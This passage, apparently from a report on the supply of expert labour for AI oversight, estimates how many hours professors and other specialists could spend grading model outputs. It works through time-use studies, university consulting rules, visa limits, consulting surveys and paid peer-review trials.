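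The Boise State study found much less research time. Research took 17% of working time on weekdays and 27% at weekends, or about 11 hours a week, while teaching took 24.5 hours. Five hours of oversight a week would displace 44% of that research time. Thirty volunteers from one university are too few to generalise from, but the calculation shows why the figure for research universities may not apply where people teach more.

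Ziker's categories also show how meetings and email break up a professor's week. Meetings took 17% of weekday working time and email 13%, while primary research took 3% and writing manuscripts 2%. (The 17% for research as a whole includes research-related meetings, email and reading.) Grading a proof or designing a task can take several hours of concentration, so a professor with five free hours scattered between meetings might not be able to use them for that kind of oversight.

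### Why reported weeks run long

Few salaried specialists record their hours, so most have to estimate them. Barrett and Hamermesh (2016), in *Labor Supply Elasticities*, give three reasons why such estimates differ from time diaries. People misremember, a "usual" week is less clearly defined than the previous day, and the estimate doesn't have to fit with the time they spend on everything else. A diary has to add up to 24 hours, so someone who reports 11 hours of work, eight of sleep, four with the children and two of travel has counted 25 and must revise an entry.

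Barrett and Hamermesh argue that the error grows with pay, because working time stands out more to higher earners. Specialists earn more than most people, so their estimates could be among the worst affected. But the evidence comes from hourly-paid workers and may not apply to professors. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002) suggests that errors also arise because many service jobs consist of tasks to finish, not a set number of hours. This explanation fits professional work better. A professor may clearly remember finishing a grant application on Sunday but not know whether it took three hours or five.

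Researchers disagree about how much people overstate their working hours. Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *The overestimated workweek revisited*, put the overstatement at 5–10% and found that most of it came from people who claimed long weeks. A reply in the same journal, *Is the workweek really overestimated*, disputes their analysis and reports that people overstate their hours for a usual week but are right on average about the hours they actually worked last week. The academics in Hamermesh's study overstated their usual week by 1.1 hours, or about 2%, which is within sampling error. Myers and colleagues asked about a typical future week, which is closer to the "usual hours" question, so some overstatement is plausible, though 10% would be at the high end.

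A small overstatement of working hours can greatly change an estimate of slack, because slack is what remains after subtracting a large number. Suppose an analyst assumes that professors could work at most 60 hours a week. With a reported week of 49.4 hours, each has 10.6 hours of slack. If professors overstate their hours by 10%, they actually work 44.9 hours and have 15.1 hours of slack, which is 42% more. The 60-hour maximum matters just as much, and there is no good way to choose it. People's own accounts of the longest week they could manage would probably be exaggerated in the same way.

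The correction, however, increases the share of research time that oversight would displace. If research still takes 36% of the shorter week, it amounts to 16.2 hours, and a five-hour contract would displace 31% of it instead of 28%. The extra time is all outside work, and professors already use it for something else.

Individual reports are less reliable than averages. In Barrett and Hamermesh's four groups of workers, usual weekly hours and diary hours had similar averages but a correlation of only about 0.5. This is partly because a single day is a poor guide to a whole week. Still, a developer should not rely on a single question about weekly hours to decide which applicants have time.

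### Physicians and lawyers

Much oversight work is clinical or legal, and professors' weeks may be a poor guide to those professions. Hamermesh compared his academics with other people who had doctorates or professional degrees, including physicians and lawyers. This comparison group recalled working 45.5 hours a week, and their diaries showed 45.4. The comparison barely changed when he left out people with professional degrees. Physicians and lawyers taken together therefore probably work about as long as other highly educated people, though long weeks in one profession could offset shorter weeks in the other. The group also includes people with law or medical degrees who no longer practise.

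Academics' hours vary more over the year, which may matter more than the total. Academics worked 47.4 hours a week from September to May and 38.9 from June to August, a fall of 8.5 hours, while the comparison group's hours fell by only 2.9. The estimate of the academics' fall is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 15 hours, but it is plausible because universities, unlike most hospitals and law firms, have long breaks between terms. Professors might therefore be easier to recruit than physicians for a project that needs many hours in July.

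The national survey of professors gives some idea of the week in academic medicine. Clinical work averages 8% of professors' time, but the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, so a minority must do most of it. Those figures would fit a population in which one professor in seven spent 58% of the week with patients and the others spent none, though the real distribution is surely less tidy. In a 49.4-hour week, a physician at 58% would have about 29 clinical hours and 21 hours for everything else, nearly a quarter of which would go to five hours of oversight. Using the average of four clinical hours would badly underestimate how much of this physician's week has a fixed schedule.

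If a practising physician took the five hours out of patient care, patients, who have no part in the contract, would also be worse off. Assuming 20 minutes per appointment, there would be 15 fewer appointments a week. Doing the oversight in the evening would avoid that. Hamermesh's comparison group worked between 7 and 10 p.m. on 19% of days, against 23% for academics, so most of their evenings are free of paid work, though they may well want to keep them free.

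### Evidence from other countries

Research time varies at least as much outside the United States. *Requisitioned academic time*, a study of university faculty in China, reports that they spend an average of about 27 hours a week on research, including weekends. Five hours of oversight would take 18% of that, but the standard deviation is 18 hours, so many faculty have far less research time than the average.

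Many of the Chinese academics did administrative work during the day and their own research at night or during holidays. An oversight contract that filled their evenings would therefore displace research, even though an employer might regard those evenings as free time.

Estimates of how much time Austrian professors spend on research depend heavily on how research is defined. *The political economy of academic publishing* cites a 2017 study by the Austrian Union of University Professors, in which research, including project applications, took 25% of professors' working time. Professors in the paper's own sample reported 35% under a deliberately broad definition of scientific activity. In a 40-hour week, these shares amount to 10 and 14 hours, so a contract for five hours a week would take 50% or 36% of research time. The closest American figure is the 44% that Myers and colleagues found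 for research and fundraising together, but both the populations and the definitions differ.

### From busy to unavailable

Time-use surveys show that specialists' weeks are full, so oversight would have to displace something they do now. The surveys provide no direct evidence that specialists would not give up any current activity, so a full week doesn't mean they have no time for oversight.

There is good evidence that researchers feel short of time. Research Information's *Only 45 per cent of researchers have sufficient time for research* covers a 2025 Elsevier survey of more than 3,200 academic and corporate researchers in 113 countries. In the same survey, 68% said that the pressure to publish had grown in the past two to three years. People in that position have an obvious reason to refuse work that would cut into their research. But the question was about time for research, not willingness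 to take on other work, and someone who wants more time in the laboratory might still swap five hours of committee meetings for five paid hours of grading proofs if their university allowed it.

In the same survey, 58% said AI tools currently save them time. Elsevier sells such tools, so it has an interest in that result. Even if the savings are real, researchers who already lack time for research will probably use much of the saved time for it.

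The pandemic partly tested whether people with full weeks can work longer. In a study of academics around the world, *The adaptation of academics to the Covid-19 crisis*, Horta, Panova and colleagues (2022) found that those who already worked long hours began working even longer ones. The increase was similar for men and women and across disciplines. At Iowa State, faculty worked about as many hours on average in 2021 as in 2019 but divided them differently. Academics therefore met new demands both by working longer and by reallocating their hours, the two options open to an overseer.

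The pandemic is weak evidence about oversight, because academics had little choice about adapting their work in an emergency but can decline an oversight contract. Horta and colleagues also warn that the longer hours may have contributed to stress and burnout. A specialist might work an extra five hours a week for one semester and then stop, so extrapolating those hours to a full year would overstate the supply.

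Having spare time does not make someone available either. If academics work 8.5 fewer hours a week over a 13-week summer, each has about 110 extra hours, close to the 120 each participant gave in the invented example at the start. But Hamermesh suggests that people may value those summers for the time with their families, especially if they have children at school. A developer might find it easier to buy five hours from a professor who dislikes her committee work than from one who has July off.

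The same time-use data are therefore compatible with very different amounts of oversight. If 2% of 1,000 professors, all working 49.4 hours a week, each did five hours of oversight a week for 30 weeks, they would deliver 3,000 hours, while 20% would deliver 30,000. A survey of the professors' weeks, taken before anyone offered them oversight work, would give the same result in both cases.

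## Surveys and employer rules on outside work

Whether 2% or 20% of professors would do oversight depends on what their employers allow, what they want to do, and what someone offers them. The participation share, *p*, is easy to confuse with the share of specialists who may do outside work and the share who say they would take it, both of which are larger.

In an invented group of 100 specialists, 80 have permission to do outside work and 50 say they would do some. If permission and willingness are unrelated, 40 people have both, although the overlap could be anywhere from 30 to 50. It would be larger than 40 if, for example, people who want outside work tend to choose employers that allow it. If a quarter of the 40 find suitable work and do it that year, *p* is 10%.

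Using the 80% as *p* would overstate participation by a factor of eight, and using the 50% by a factor of five. Multiplying the observed 10% by 0.8 and 0.5 to allow for permission and willingness gives 4%, which is too low, because the ten people who did the work were already willing and had permission (unless some broke their employer's rules).

### The one-day-a-week rule

American universities commonly let full-time faculty spend about one working day a week on outside work. George Washington University's *One-Day-A-Week Rule Guidance* defines a day as eight hours and applies the limit to the average over the academic year. Faculty may also do outside work on evenings and weekends. In summer, those on nine-month appointments generally have no limit, though any funded research they are paid for must come first. Those on twelve-month contracts keep the eight-hour weekly limit all year.

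The limit comes to 312 hours over a 39-week academic year. An oversight contract of five hours a week for 30 weeks would use 150 of those hours, so the time limit alone would stop few professors from taking one. It matters most to those who already consult for nearly a day a week, and they may be the most interested in more outside work.

Columbia University's *Faculty Consulting* sets a similar limit of 20% of the time in which the university expects a professor's services. Syracuse University's *Consulting During the Academic Year* also sets a normal maximum of one day a week, but a professor needs a dean's written approval before starting, so professors aren't automatically entitled to that time.

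Syracuse's conflict-of-interest terms also bar faculty from outside work that puts them in opposition to the university's interests, and from consulting privately for a company on a project that an agreement between that company and the university already covers. For instance, a computer scientist whose laboratory tests a model under such an agreement could not also take a private contract to test it, but could probably grade physics answers for a different developer.

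Research grants add further conditions. At George Washington University, a grant's terms override the one-day rule if they are stricter. Columbia University notes that US federal research funders require applicants to disclose some consulting, including work that obliges them to conceal information about it. An AI training contract with a strict confidentiality clause might therefore need to be disclosed. The disclosure rules don't prohibit such work, but some professors may decline it to avoid the paperwork.

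All three universities are private, and their rules are not a representative sample. British rules vary more. Slater, Struwe and colleagues (2026), in *Why academics should do more consulting*, examined policies at 30 research-intensive universities in the UK, about two-thirds of which publish their rules. Some set no limit on the time academics can spend on consulting through the university, some allow 30 days a year or fewer, and some allow it only in personal time. Two of the published policies prohibit private consulting. Universities that handle the contract keep 10% to 40% of the fee, so an academic whose client pays £100 an hour would receive £60 to £90 before tax.

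### Company and government employees

Most employed doctorate holders work in business or government, where a one-day allowance is much less common. Companies set their rules on outside work in individual employment contracts, which they rarely publish. A contract may require the employer's consent to any second job, forbid work for competitors, or claim ownership of inventions related to the business. These terms could particularly restrict a software engineer, because many technology companies now compete with AI developers. They may matter less to a chemist at a paint manufacturer, who would still have to avoid using the company's confidential knowledge when writing problems.

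American federal employees may not take outside work that conflicts with their official duties, and some agencies require advance approval. A government physicist who advises on the purchase of AI systems would have a clearer conflict than one who measures the properties of steel.

No public dataset appears to show what share of industrial scientists could take a side contract. An estimate for a field with many industrial scientists, such as chemistry, therefore needs a wide range for *p*. Applying the universities' one-day rule to the whole field would include many people who don't have permission to do outside work.

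### Temporary visas

Immigration law can prevent a specialist from taking a side contract even when the employer agrees to it. Temporary visa holders earned 53% of the doctorates in mathematics and statistics that American universities awarded in 2023, and 62% of those in computer and information sciences, according to National Science Foundation data cited by ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank. Of the temporary visa holders who earned science and engineering doctorates that year, 85% reported that their next position was in the United States.

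Many of them later work on an H-1B visa, which allows a skilled worker to work for an employer that has petitioned for them. If the person works for more than one employer, each must file a separate petition unless an established agent files it, according to the federal regulation reproduced in *8 CFR 214.2(h)* by NAFSA, an association of international educators. An H-1B petition also needs a labor condition application certified by the Department of Labor. An eligible worker can start the second job once the new employer has filed the petition, without waiting for a decision.

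The regulation therefore allows a side job, but only if the buyer acts as an employer and does the paperwork. Duke University's *Required Activities for Maintaining Status* tells H-1B holders that a second employer must file before the work begins. Iowa State University's *Employment Limitations* tells them that they cannot earn consulting fees, or even honoraria, from anyone else for services performed in the United States.

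AI training companies often hire people as contractors, which makes a petition impractical. Handshake, a careers company that recruits students and specialists for AI training, has detailed eligibility rules that exclude people on H-1B visas, J-1 visas (which many postdoctoral researchers hold) and TN visas (for Canadian and Mexican professionals). The company explains that most of these visas require an employer-employee relationship, which it doesn't offer. However, Handshake's *Introduction to the MOVE Program* lists J-1 and H-1B as examples of valid authorization and leaves participants to check their own position. The detailed rules are the safer guide and fit the regulation better.

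Under these restrictions, a person can gain and lose permission several times in one career. Suppose a mathematician comes to the United States on a student visa. According to Auburn University's *International students*, she can do up to 12 months of practical training before graduation and 12 months after it, and science and engineering graduates can then extend the training by 24 months. Handshake accepts people in the ordinary training periods if their university approves, though not for every project. It excludes people on the extension. She could therefore do AI training work in her first year after the doctorate, become ineligible for the next two years, remain so on an H-1B, and regain eligibility when she becomes a permanent resident.

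The 53% figure covers only new mathematicians, so subtracting 53% from a count of everyone with a doctorate in mathematics would remove far too many people. Suppose half of the mathematicians who start work in the United States each year hold temporary visas, and that each of them cannot do contract work for the first eight years of a 36-year career. At any time, the restriction would affect half of the mathematicians in their first eight years, but only 11% of all mathematicians in the group. Including people with foreign doctorates would raise the number affected, but an estimate that takes *N* from the American doctorate survey already excludes them and should exclude them here too.

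The loss could still be larger than 11% of the hours. Recent graduates earn less and have fewer family and administrative duties than senior colleagues, so they may be more likely than average to want the work.

### What economists say they would do

The best survey of willingness concerns a different kind of outside work, legal consulting, such as writing an expert report for one side of a lawsuit. *Gender and the Consulting Academic Economist* (Del Rossi and Hersch, 2020) surveyed academic economists about this work. More than 1,200 took part, according to Econ Focus (2021), the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Asked whether they would be willing to consult in future, 54.6% said yes, 33.8% said maybe and 11.6% said no.

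The economists who said no could give several reasons:

| Reason for refusing | Share of those who said no |
|---|---|
| No interest | 59.1% |
| No time | 56.7% |
| Do not need the money | 49.6% |
| Field or expertise does not match | 26.8% |
| Ethical concerns | 18.9% |
| Too stressful | 15.8% |
| Dislike of the adversarial process | 13.4% |
| Lack of self-confidence | 10.2% |
| Unpredictable deadlines | 9.5% |
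| Not enough experience | 9.5% |
| Too much travel | 7.1% |
| Stress of trial | 4.7% |

Some of these objections would largely disappear in oversight work, which usually involves no travel, trial or opposing lawyer. But the three most common reasons would apply equally to grading model outputs. Half of those who refused said they didn't need the money, so higher pay might have little effect on them. Ethical concerns might be more common in oversight work, since some specialists object to helping AI developers at all.

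The percentages are based on only about 140 people (11.6% of 1,200). The table also leaves out the third of respondents who said "maybe", whose reasons for hesitating would be a better guide to whom a developer could persuade.

A yes in the survey doesn't commit anyone to a particular number of hours. Del Rossi and Hersch found that nearly two-thirds of respondents had consulted at some point and 40% had done so in the previous five years. The average share consulting in any given year was therefore between 8%, if each of that 40% consulted in only one of the five years, and 40%, if they all consulted every year. The share who said yes is about 1.4 to 7 times that annual share.

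Lack of demand probably explains part of that gap. Women in the survey were about as willing to consult as men but less likely to have done it, so who consults depends on more than willingness. An economist may be happy to write an expert report but never hear from a lawyer. If AI developers approached far more people than law firms do, a larger share of those willing to do the work might take part.

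Economists may be a poor guide to other fields. Lawyers regularly need experts on wages, competition and regulation, so economists have a large market for their advice and know roughly what the work involves. Few companies seek advice from number theorists. Mathematicians might therefore be more willing than economists, because fewer of them have other offers, or less willing, because outside work is not a normal part of their profession. Biologists often have experiments that need attention at fixed times, and those with ties to drug companies may face stricter conflict-of-interest rules. People who have done consulting may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. The economists' 54.6% could be too high or too low for mathematicians or biologists, and we can't tell which from the survey.

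No published survey appears to have asked a representative group of specialists whether they would do AI training work. Briefly's *PhDs are turning to side hustles to make ends meet* summarises the nearest recent evidence, a *Nature* poll of about 1,200 PhD researchers, 46% of whom had done side work during their doctorates. Some said their stipends did not cover the cost of living. These students have a stronger reason to take paid work than a tenured economist does, but a headcount of doctorate holders would not include them. The 46% also covers every kind of side work, from tutoring to bar shifts.

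### How much time American faculty sell

Older American studies measured how much time faculty spent consulting as well as how many consulted. *Faculty Consulting* (Boyer and Lewis, 1984) cites research from 1969 and 1975 in which 37% of college and university faculty consulted for pay in an average week. About 19% consulted for more than half a day and 6% for more than a whole day, with no change between the two years.

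These figures overlap, since everyone in the 6% is also in the 19% and the 37%. Subtracting them gives separate groups. With a working day of eight hours and a typical value for each group, the average follows:

| Paid consulting in an average week | Share of faculty | Assumed hours | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| Up to half a day | 18% | 2 | 0.36 |
| Between half a day and a day | 13% | 6 | 0.78 |
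| More than a day | 6% | 10 | 0.60 |
| All faculty | 100% | | 1.74 |

The average is about 1.7 hours a week per faculty member, or 4.7 hours for each person who consulted. The hours assumed for each group are guesses. The average per faculty member would be 1.0 hour if everyone were at the bottom of their group's range, and 2.7 hours if everyone were at the top and the busiest group averaged two full days.

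On these assumptions, the busiest 6% supplied about a third of the consulting hours, and the busiest 19% supplied nearly four-fifths. Losing a few of these people would reduce the total far more than losing the same number of occasional consultants.

In the formula, 1.74 replaces both *p* and *h*. Over 48 working weeks, 1,000 faculty members would supply about 84,000 hours of consulting, equal to 42 full-time jobs. An analyst who assumed that everyone used a full eight-hour weekly allowance would get nearly five times as many hours.

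The 84 hours per person cover every kind of paid consulting, so specialists would have to do AI oversight in place of some of that work or in addition to it. In the invented group at the start of the report, the 600 active specialists delivered 7,200 hours, or 12 each, which is about a seventh of the old consulting average. The example therefore assumed a modest shift toward AI work.

Other studies from the period give different figures for how many faculty consulted. Boyer and Lewis cite one in which the share of faculty at four-year institutions who received consulting fees rose from 13% in 1962 to 48% in 1975. In another, over 54% of faculty at major universities spent some part of a normal week on paid consulting, and 16% spent more than a tenth of the week on it.

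The disagreement affects total hours less than it seems to. A tenth of a 50-hour week is five hours. If the people who consulted for between half a day and a day were spread evenly across that range, about 16% of faculty in the 37% study also consulted for more than five hours. The two studies cover different institutions, so some of the agreement may be luck. But it suggests that the studies differ mainly in the share of faculty who consulted very little, and those people add few hours to the total.

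Newer American figures are scarce, partly because NCSES no longer asks about second jobs. *The Condition of Education 1997* (1997) shows that federal faculty surveys in 1987 and 1992 counted time spent on outside consulting and freelance work separately. In surveys from that period, this work took up roughly 3% to 4% of working hours, or 1.5 to 2 hours of a 50-hour week, close to the 1.7 hours derived from the older data.

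Economists' earnings suggest a lower figure. Econ Focus reports an average rate of $267 an hour and says that consulting made up 9% of earnings over five years for those who had consulted. If they earned $180,000 a year in total, consulting would bring in $16,200, or about 61 hours' pay. Between 40% and two-thirds of economists had consulted, depending on the period, so the average across all economists would be 24 to 40 hours a year, or 0.5 to 0.8 hours in each of 48 working weeks. This is a rough calculation because the $180,000 is an assumption and well-paid economists probably charge more. Still, economists have an unusually good market for their advice and seem to sell less time than faculty in general did in the 1970s, so 1.7 hours is more likely to be too high than too low for most fields today.

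### Consulting in British universities

Britain has newer data, but the data cover contracts instead of hours. Slater and colleagues report that academic consulting contracts fell by 38%, from about 99,000 in 2014–15 to fewer than 62,000 in 2023–24. At the nine universities where they compared contracts with staff numbers, on average fewer than 10% of academics did consulting work.

The trend in consulting income rose by 31% over the decade, and income reached £566 million in 2023–24. If contracts fell by 38% while income rose by 31%, the average contract roughly doubled in value, to about £9,100, so the fall in contracts does not show a fall in available time. The time sold depends on day rates. If rates rose by less than 31%, academics sold more time in 2023–24 than ten years earlier. British consumer prices rose by about 30% over the period, so if rates only kept up with inflation and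 the income figures are in cash terms, total hours hardly changed.

Slater and colleagues suggest several reasons why academics don't consult more. Contract offices often neglect one-off projects worth less than £5,000 because the income doesn't justify the staff time. Private firms take these projects instead. Approval takes 24 hours at some universities and months at others. Consulting also gets limited recognition in evaluations of academics' work.

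The neglect of small projects fits the data best, since it would lead to fewer, larger contracts. The other obstacles may well deter people, but the study describes them at a single point in time and does not show that they got worse over the decade. It draws on policies, interviews with university staff and a survey of 76 research fellows, and it aims to persuade universities to support consulting. It is more reliable on what the obstacles are than on how much of the fall each one caused.

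Some of the missing contracts may have become private consulting that universities do not record. Perkmann (2016), in *Revealing the iceberg of academics' commercial activity*, points out that British academics need not channel commercial work through their universities and report only a fraction of it. Slater and colleagues describe academics who respond to slow procedures by consulting privately, sometimes in breach of their employer's terms. A slower contract office could therefore reduce the official count without reducing the amount of consulting.

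A survey that directly asked more than 18,000 British academics also found a fall, though over an earlier period. Times Higher Education's *Big drop in academics commercialising their research* reports that the share doing commercial consultancy fell from 15% in 2005–08 to 7% in 2012–15. A shift to private contracts would not obviously lower that figure, so at least part of the decline in those years was probably real.

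The national trend doesn't hold at every university. Cambridge Enterprise, the University of Cambridge's commercial arm, reports a fourfold increase in consultancy activity over a decade and says it supported more than 500 researchers in five years. It runs the service, so it has a reason to present the growth favorably. But a rise that large suggests that administrative support can increase consultancy, even if academics used to arrange some of these contracts privately.

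The British and American shares are far apart:

| Source | Group | What counts | Share who consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer and Lewis | US faculty, 1969 and 1975 | Any paid consulting in an average week | 37% |
| Boyer and Lewis | US faculty at major universities | Any paid consulting in a normal week | Over 54% |
| Del Rossi and Hersch | Academic economists | Legal consulting in the past five years | 40% |
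| Times Higher Education | UK academics, 2012–15 | Commercial consultancy | 7% |
| Slater and colleagues | Academics at nine UK universities | Contracts that universities recorded | Under 10% |

Different definitions explain some of the spread. A professor who advised a charity for a fee would count in the old American studies but perhaps not in the British survey of commercial work. One who consulted for a single day in March might still report a few minutes in an "average week". The official British count misses private work, which anonymous American respondents had no reason to hide. These differences are too large for the table to show that American academics are five times as willing as British ones to do outside work.

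University contract counts are a particularly weak guide to AI oversight. Handshake contracts with its workers directly as independent contractors, typically for 5 to 20 hours a week, and a British university would have no record of this unless the academic reported it. A contract office's reluctance to handle small projects would not stop the work either, although an academic might still need permission. Direct surveys record only the work people did. A mathematician who never received an offer and one who turned down five both count as people who don't consult, but they might respond very differently to a developer offering oversight work.

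## Experiments on whether pay draws out more expert time

In an experiment, unlike a survey of outside work, the researchers offer the pay themselves. If they choose at random who gets an offer, any difference in what the two groups then do is due to either the pay or luck.

### Labour supply elasticity

Economists measure the response to pay as an elasticity, the percentage change in hours offered for a 1% change in pay. Suppose 50 specialists each grade model outputs for 4 hours a week at $100 an hour, for a total of 200 hours. The developer then raises the rate to $110. One more specialist joins and the average rises to 4.04 hours, for a total of 206. The 10% raise has increased hours by 3%, so the elasticity is 0.3.

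About two-thirds of that increase came from a new person joining, which changes *p* in the formula. The rest came from people working longer, which changes *h* or *w*. A group could respond strongly in one way and hardly in the other, so a study of one is weak evidence about the other.

The elasticity can also be negative. A specialist who wants an extra $12,000 a year has to grade for 120 hours at $100 an hour but only 80 hours at $150. Higher pay encourages work by making each hour off more expensive, but it also makes people richer, so they can afford more time off. High earners are the most likely to choose more time off.

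### Paying referees

Refereeing for a journal closely resembles AI oversight. A specialist referee reads technical work, looks for faults and writes a judgement, usually without pay.

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, ran a randomised trial with 1,500 referees at the Journal of Public Economics. One group had six weeks to submit a report, a second had four weeks, and a third had four weeks and $100 for meeting the deadline. A fourth group learned that the journal would publish their turnaround times. The $100 cut the median review time by about eight days but had little or no effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. Tenured professors responded less than other referees to the cash and more to the prospect of having their times published.

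In *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues report a trial at Critical Care Medicine that ran from September 2023 to March 2024. In alternating two-week blocks, the journal either offered $250 for a completed review with every invitation or offered no payment. It sent 715 invitations for 131 manuscripts. The acceptance rate was five percentage points higher with the offer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of invitations that led to a completed review was nearly eight points higher, which is barely statistically significant.

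Biology Open changed much more than the fee. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) describes a pilot in the second half of 2024 in which the journal signed contracts with 80 reviewers in advance. Some received £220 per manuscript, and others received a retainer of £600 a quarter for reviewing up to three manuscripts on request. Everyone had four working days to submit a report, and an editor could refuse payment for a useless one. The pilot covered only about 20 manuscripts, but the journal made the £220 version its default in 2025. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* compares that year's paid reviews with the journal's conventional ones.

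| | Public Economics | Critical Care Medicine | Biology Open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $100 for meeting the deadline | $250 per review | £220 per review, if good and on time |
| Invitations accepted, unpaid and paid | Little or no difference | 48% and 53% | 23% and 67% |
| Accepted reviews completed, unpaid and paid | Not compared here | 88% and 94% | 87% and 98% |
| Speed | Median about 8 days shorter | Median 12 days unpaid, 11 paid | Average first decision after 37.7 working days unpaid, 5.5 paid |
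| Quality | Little or no difference | Median score of 75 in both groups | Fewer low scores when paid |

At 2025 exchange rates, £220 was somewhat more than $250. The fees were therefore similar, but acceptance rose by 5 points at one journal and 44 points at the other, so the fee alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Most of the difference probably comes from whom Biology Open asked. Its paid reviewers had already signed a contract to review quickly for money, while its unpaid reviewers were ordinary scientists who received an email. If the journal had to approach 1,000 people to sign up 80, a 67% acceptance rate among the 80 would amount to 5% of the people approached. A review of the pilot on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, includes a request for the number of people the journal contacted and the number who declined. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a participation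 share from the trial.

The manuscripts differed too. Gorelick (2026), the journal's editor-in-chief, explains in *Biology Open 2025* that some papers went through conventional review because no contracted reviewer had the right expertise. Any journal might struggle to find referees for those papers, which would make unpaid review look worse than it is. A developer's pool of contracted specialists could have the same gaps.

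The Critical Care Medicine experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect of payment alone. But Cotton and colleagues assigned payment by alternating blocks of time instead of randomising individuals, and several invitations often concerned the same manuscript, so the result is less certain than it would be with 715 independent invitations.

### What a fee buys

The extra reviews at Critical Care Medicine came partly from a higher acceptance rate and partly from a higher completion rate among those who accepted. If payment had raised only the acceptance rate, completed reviews would have risen by about 4 per 100 invitations. The higher completion rate added about 3 more. Both effects concern a single review, and neither shows whether someone who had finished one would do a second in the same month.

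Each additional review cost the journal about $1,640, more than six times the fee. Per 100 paid invitations, it received about 50 reviews and owed $12,440, but it would have received 42 of those reviews without paying, which left only 7.6 extra reviews. Few specialists grade model outputs for free, so a developer would not face quite this problem, but if it raised its rate, it would still have to pay the higher rate to people who would have accepted the lower one.

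The $100 payment at the Journal of Public Economics sped up reports, but faster reports do not necessarily mean more hours of refereeing. A referee who spends five hours on a report in week three instead of week five has supplied the same five hours. Chetty and colleagues found no sign that the referees slowed down at other journals to collect the $100, so the faster reports did not obviously take time from other refereeing, though they could have taken time from the referees' own research.

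None of the trials found that payment lowered quality, though the measurements were coarse. At Critical Care Medicine, editors scored only 205 of the 333 reports, according to *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025). *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025) defines a score of 75 as comments that helped the editor reach a decision. In the Biology Open pilot, every report got the top mark on a three-point scale, but the editors apparently knew which reviews the journal had paid for, according to the PREreview comment. A report that helps an editor decide can still miss the error that an AI developer would be paying someone to find.

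The retainer is the part of the pilot closest to an oversight contract, because it paid reviewers to be available. Reviewers received £600 whether they got one manuscript or three, so the cost per review ranged from £200 to £600. Payments to reviewers came to £16,820, or about £840 for each of the 20 manuscripts, compared with £440 to £660 for two or three freelance reviews. EASE estimates that the whole pilot cost £50,000 to £60,000 including staff, software and legal fees, although much of that was start-up costs.

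### More hours from people who have already joined

Referee trials cannot produce an ordinary elasticity, because the unpaid group earns zero, so any fee is an infinite percentage increase. Studies of flexible work start from a positive wage and measure how existing workers respond when it rises.

Fehr and Goette (2007), in *Do Workers Work More if Wages Are High?*, studied bicycle messengers in Zurich who could choose how many shifts to work. For four weeks, a randomly chosen group earned a 25% higher commission. They worked about 30% more shifts, an elasticity of roughly 1.2, but brought in about 6% less revenue per shift, so their total revenue rose by about 22%. Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2021), in *Uber versus Taxi*, offered randomly chosen Uber drivers in Boston a chance to drive without paying the company's commission, and also found an elasticity of about 1.2.

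These are good experiments, but 1.2 is probably too high for specialists over a full year. The raises were temporary, so workers had a reason to work extra shifts during the raise and rest afterward. A physicist might finish a grading project during a month of double pay and then take a month off. Drivers can also add an hour whenever they like, while a professor has lectures to give and often a one-day limit on outside work.

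The messengers' lower output per shift suggests that the quality of specialists' work may fall as their hours rise. If specialists grade for 30% more hours but tire and catch fewer faults per hour, usable hours rise by less than 30%. Paying for results might help. *ERROR*, a University of Bern project that checks published psychology research, pays its investigators a base fee plus a bonus that depends on the severity of the errors they find. The project has no comparison group on a flat fee, and the bonus gives investigators a reason to exaggerate how serious the errors are.

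Online work does not always respond strongly to pay. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) combined experiments and observational data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They estimated that an individual employer who raised pay by 10% would get only about 1% more labour, an elasticity of about 0.1. That is surprisingly low, since workers can switch to a better-paid task in seconds. This result mostly concerns whether people take up or continue a particular task, whereas the messengers and drivers were deciding how much to work in a job they already had.

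### Physicians

For highly paid specialists, the evidence comes from statistical models instead of experiments. Baltagi, Bratberg and Holmås (2005), in *A panel data study of physicians' labor supply*, followed 1,303 male hospital physicians in Norway from 1993 to 1997 and estimated a short-run elasticity of about 0.3. At that elasticity, a 10% raise would lengthen a 45-hour week to about 46.4 hours. Hours rose with pay on average, though some physicians may have responded to higher pay by working less. American specialists in well-paid fields earn more than Norwegian hospital doctors did in the 1990s and might be closer to the point where higher pay reduces hours.

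The estimate concerns the main job, and hours on a side contract could respond differently to pay for two reasons. First, the extra income is small. Someone who earns $180,000 and does 120 hours of oversight at $100 an hour gets another $12,000. Raising the rate to $150 adds $6,000, about 3% of total income, which is unlikely to lead anyone to stop. Second, oversight is a small part of the week. If a physician who works 45 hours for a hospital and 5 for a developer adds one hour of oversight, total hours rise by 2% but oversight hours rise by 20%. An elasticity of 0.3 for all working hours is therefore compatible with a much larger one for oversight.

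The choice of elasticity has a large effect on cost. The invented group from the start of the report delivered 7,200 hours. Suppose it did so at $100 an hour and the developer now pays everyone $150:

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Hours delivered at $150 | Cost of each extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Mechanical Turk | 7,500 | about $1,360 |
| 0.3 | Norwegian physicians | 8,130 | about $540 |
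| 1.2 | Messengers and Uber drivers | 11,700 | about $230 |

Each extra hour costs far more than $150 because the developer must also pay $50 more for each of the original 7,200 hours. At an elasticity of 0.1, the developer would do better to recruit new people at the old rate if finding and paying them cost less than $1,360 an hour.

### The participation share

Experts' response to referee fees is a poor guide to how they would respond to paid contract work. If a review takes five hours, a $250 fee is $50 an hour and a $100 fee is $20. AI training work for specialists can pay $100 an hour or more, which should attract more people. But referees also get things a developer may not be able to offer, such as an early look at research in their own field and the goodwill of an editor who may later handle their papers. They can also stop after one report.

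The 42% who reviewed for Critical Care Medicine without pay presumably had such reasons. The other 58%, who would not have reviewed unpaid, are the most like potential overseers. If the money discouraged nobody, the extra 7.6 reviews per 100 invitations came from this group, so $250 persuaded about 13% of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 26%, and would be wider if it accounted for invitations that shared a manuscript.

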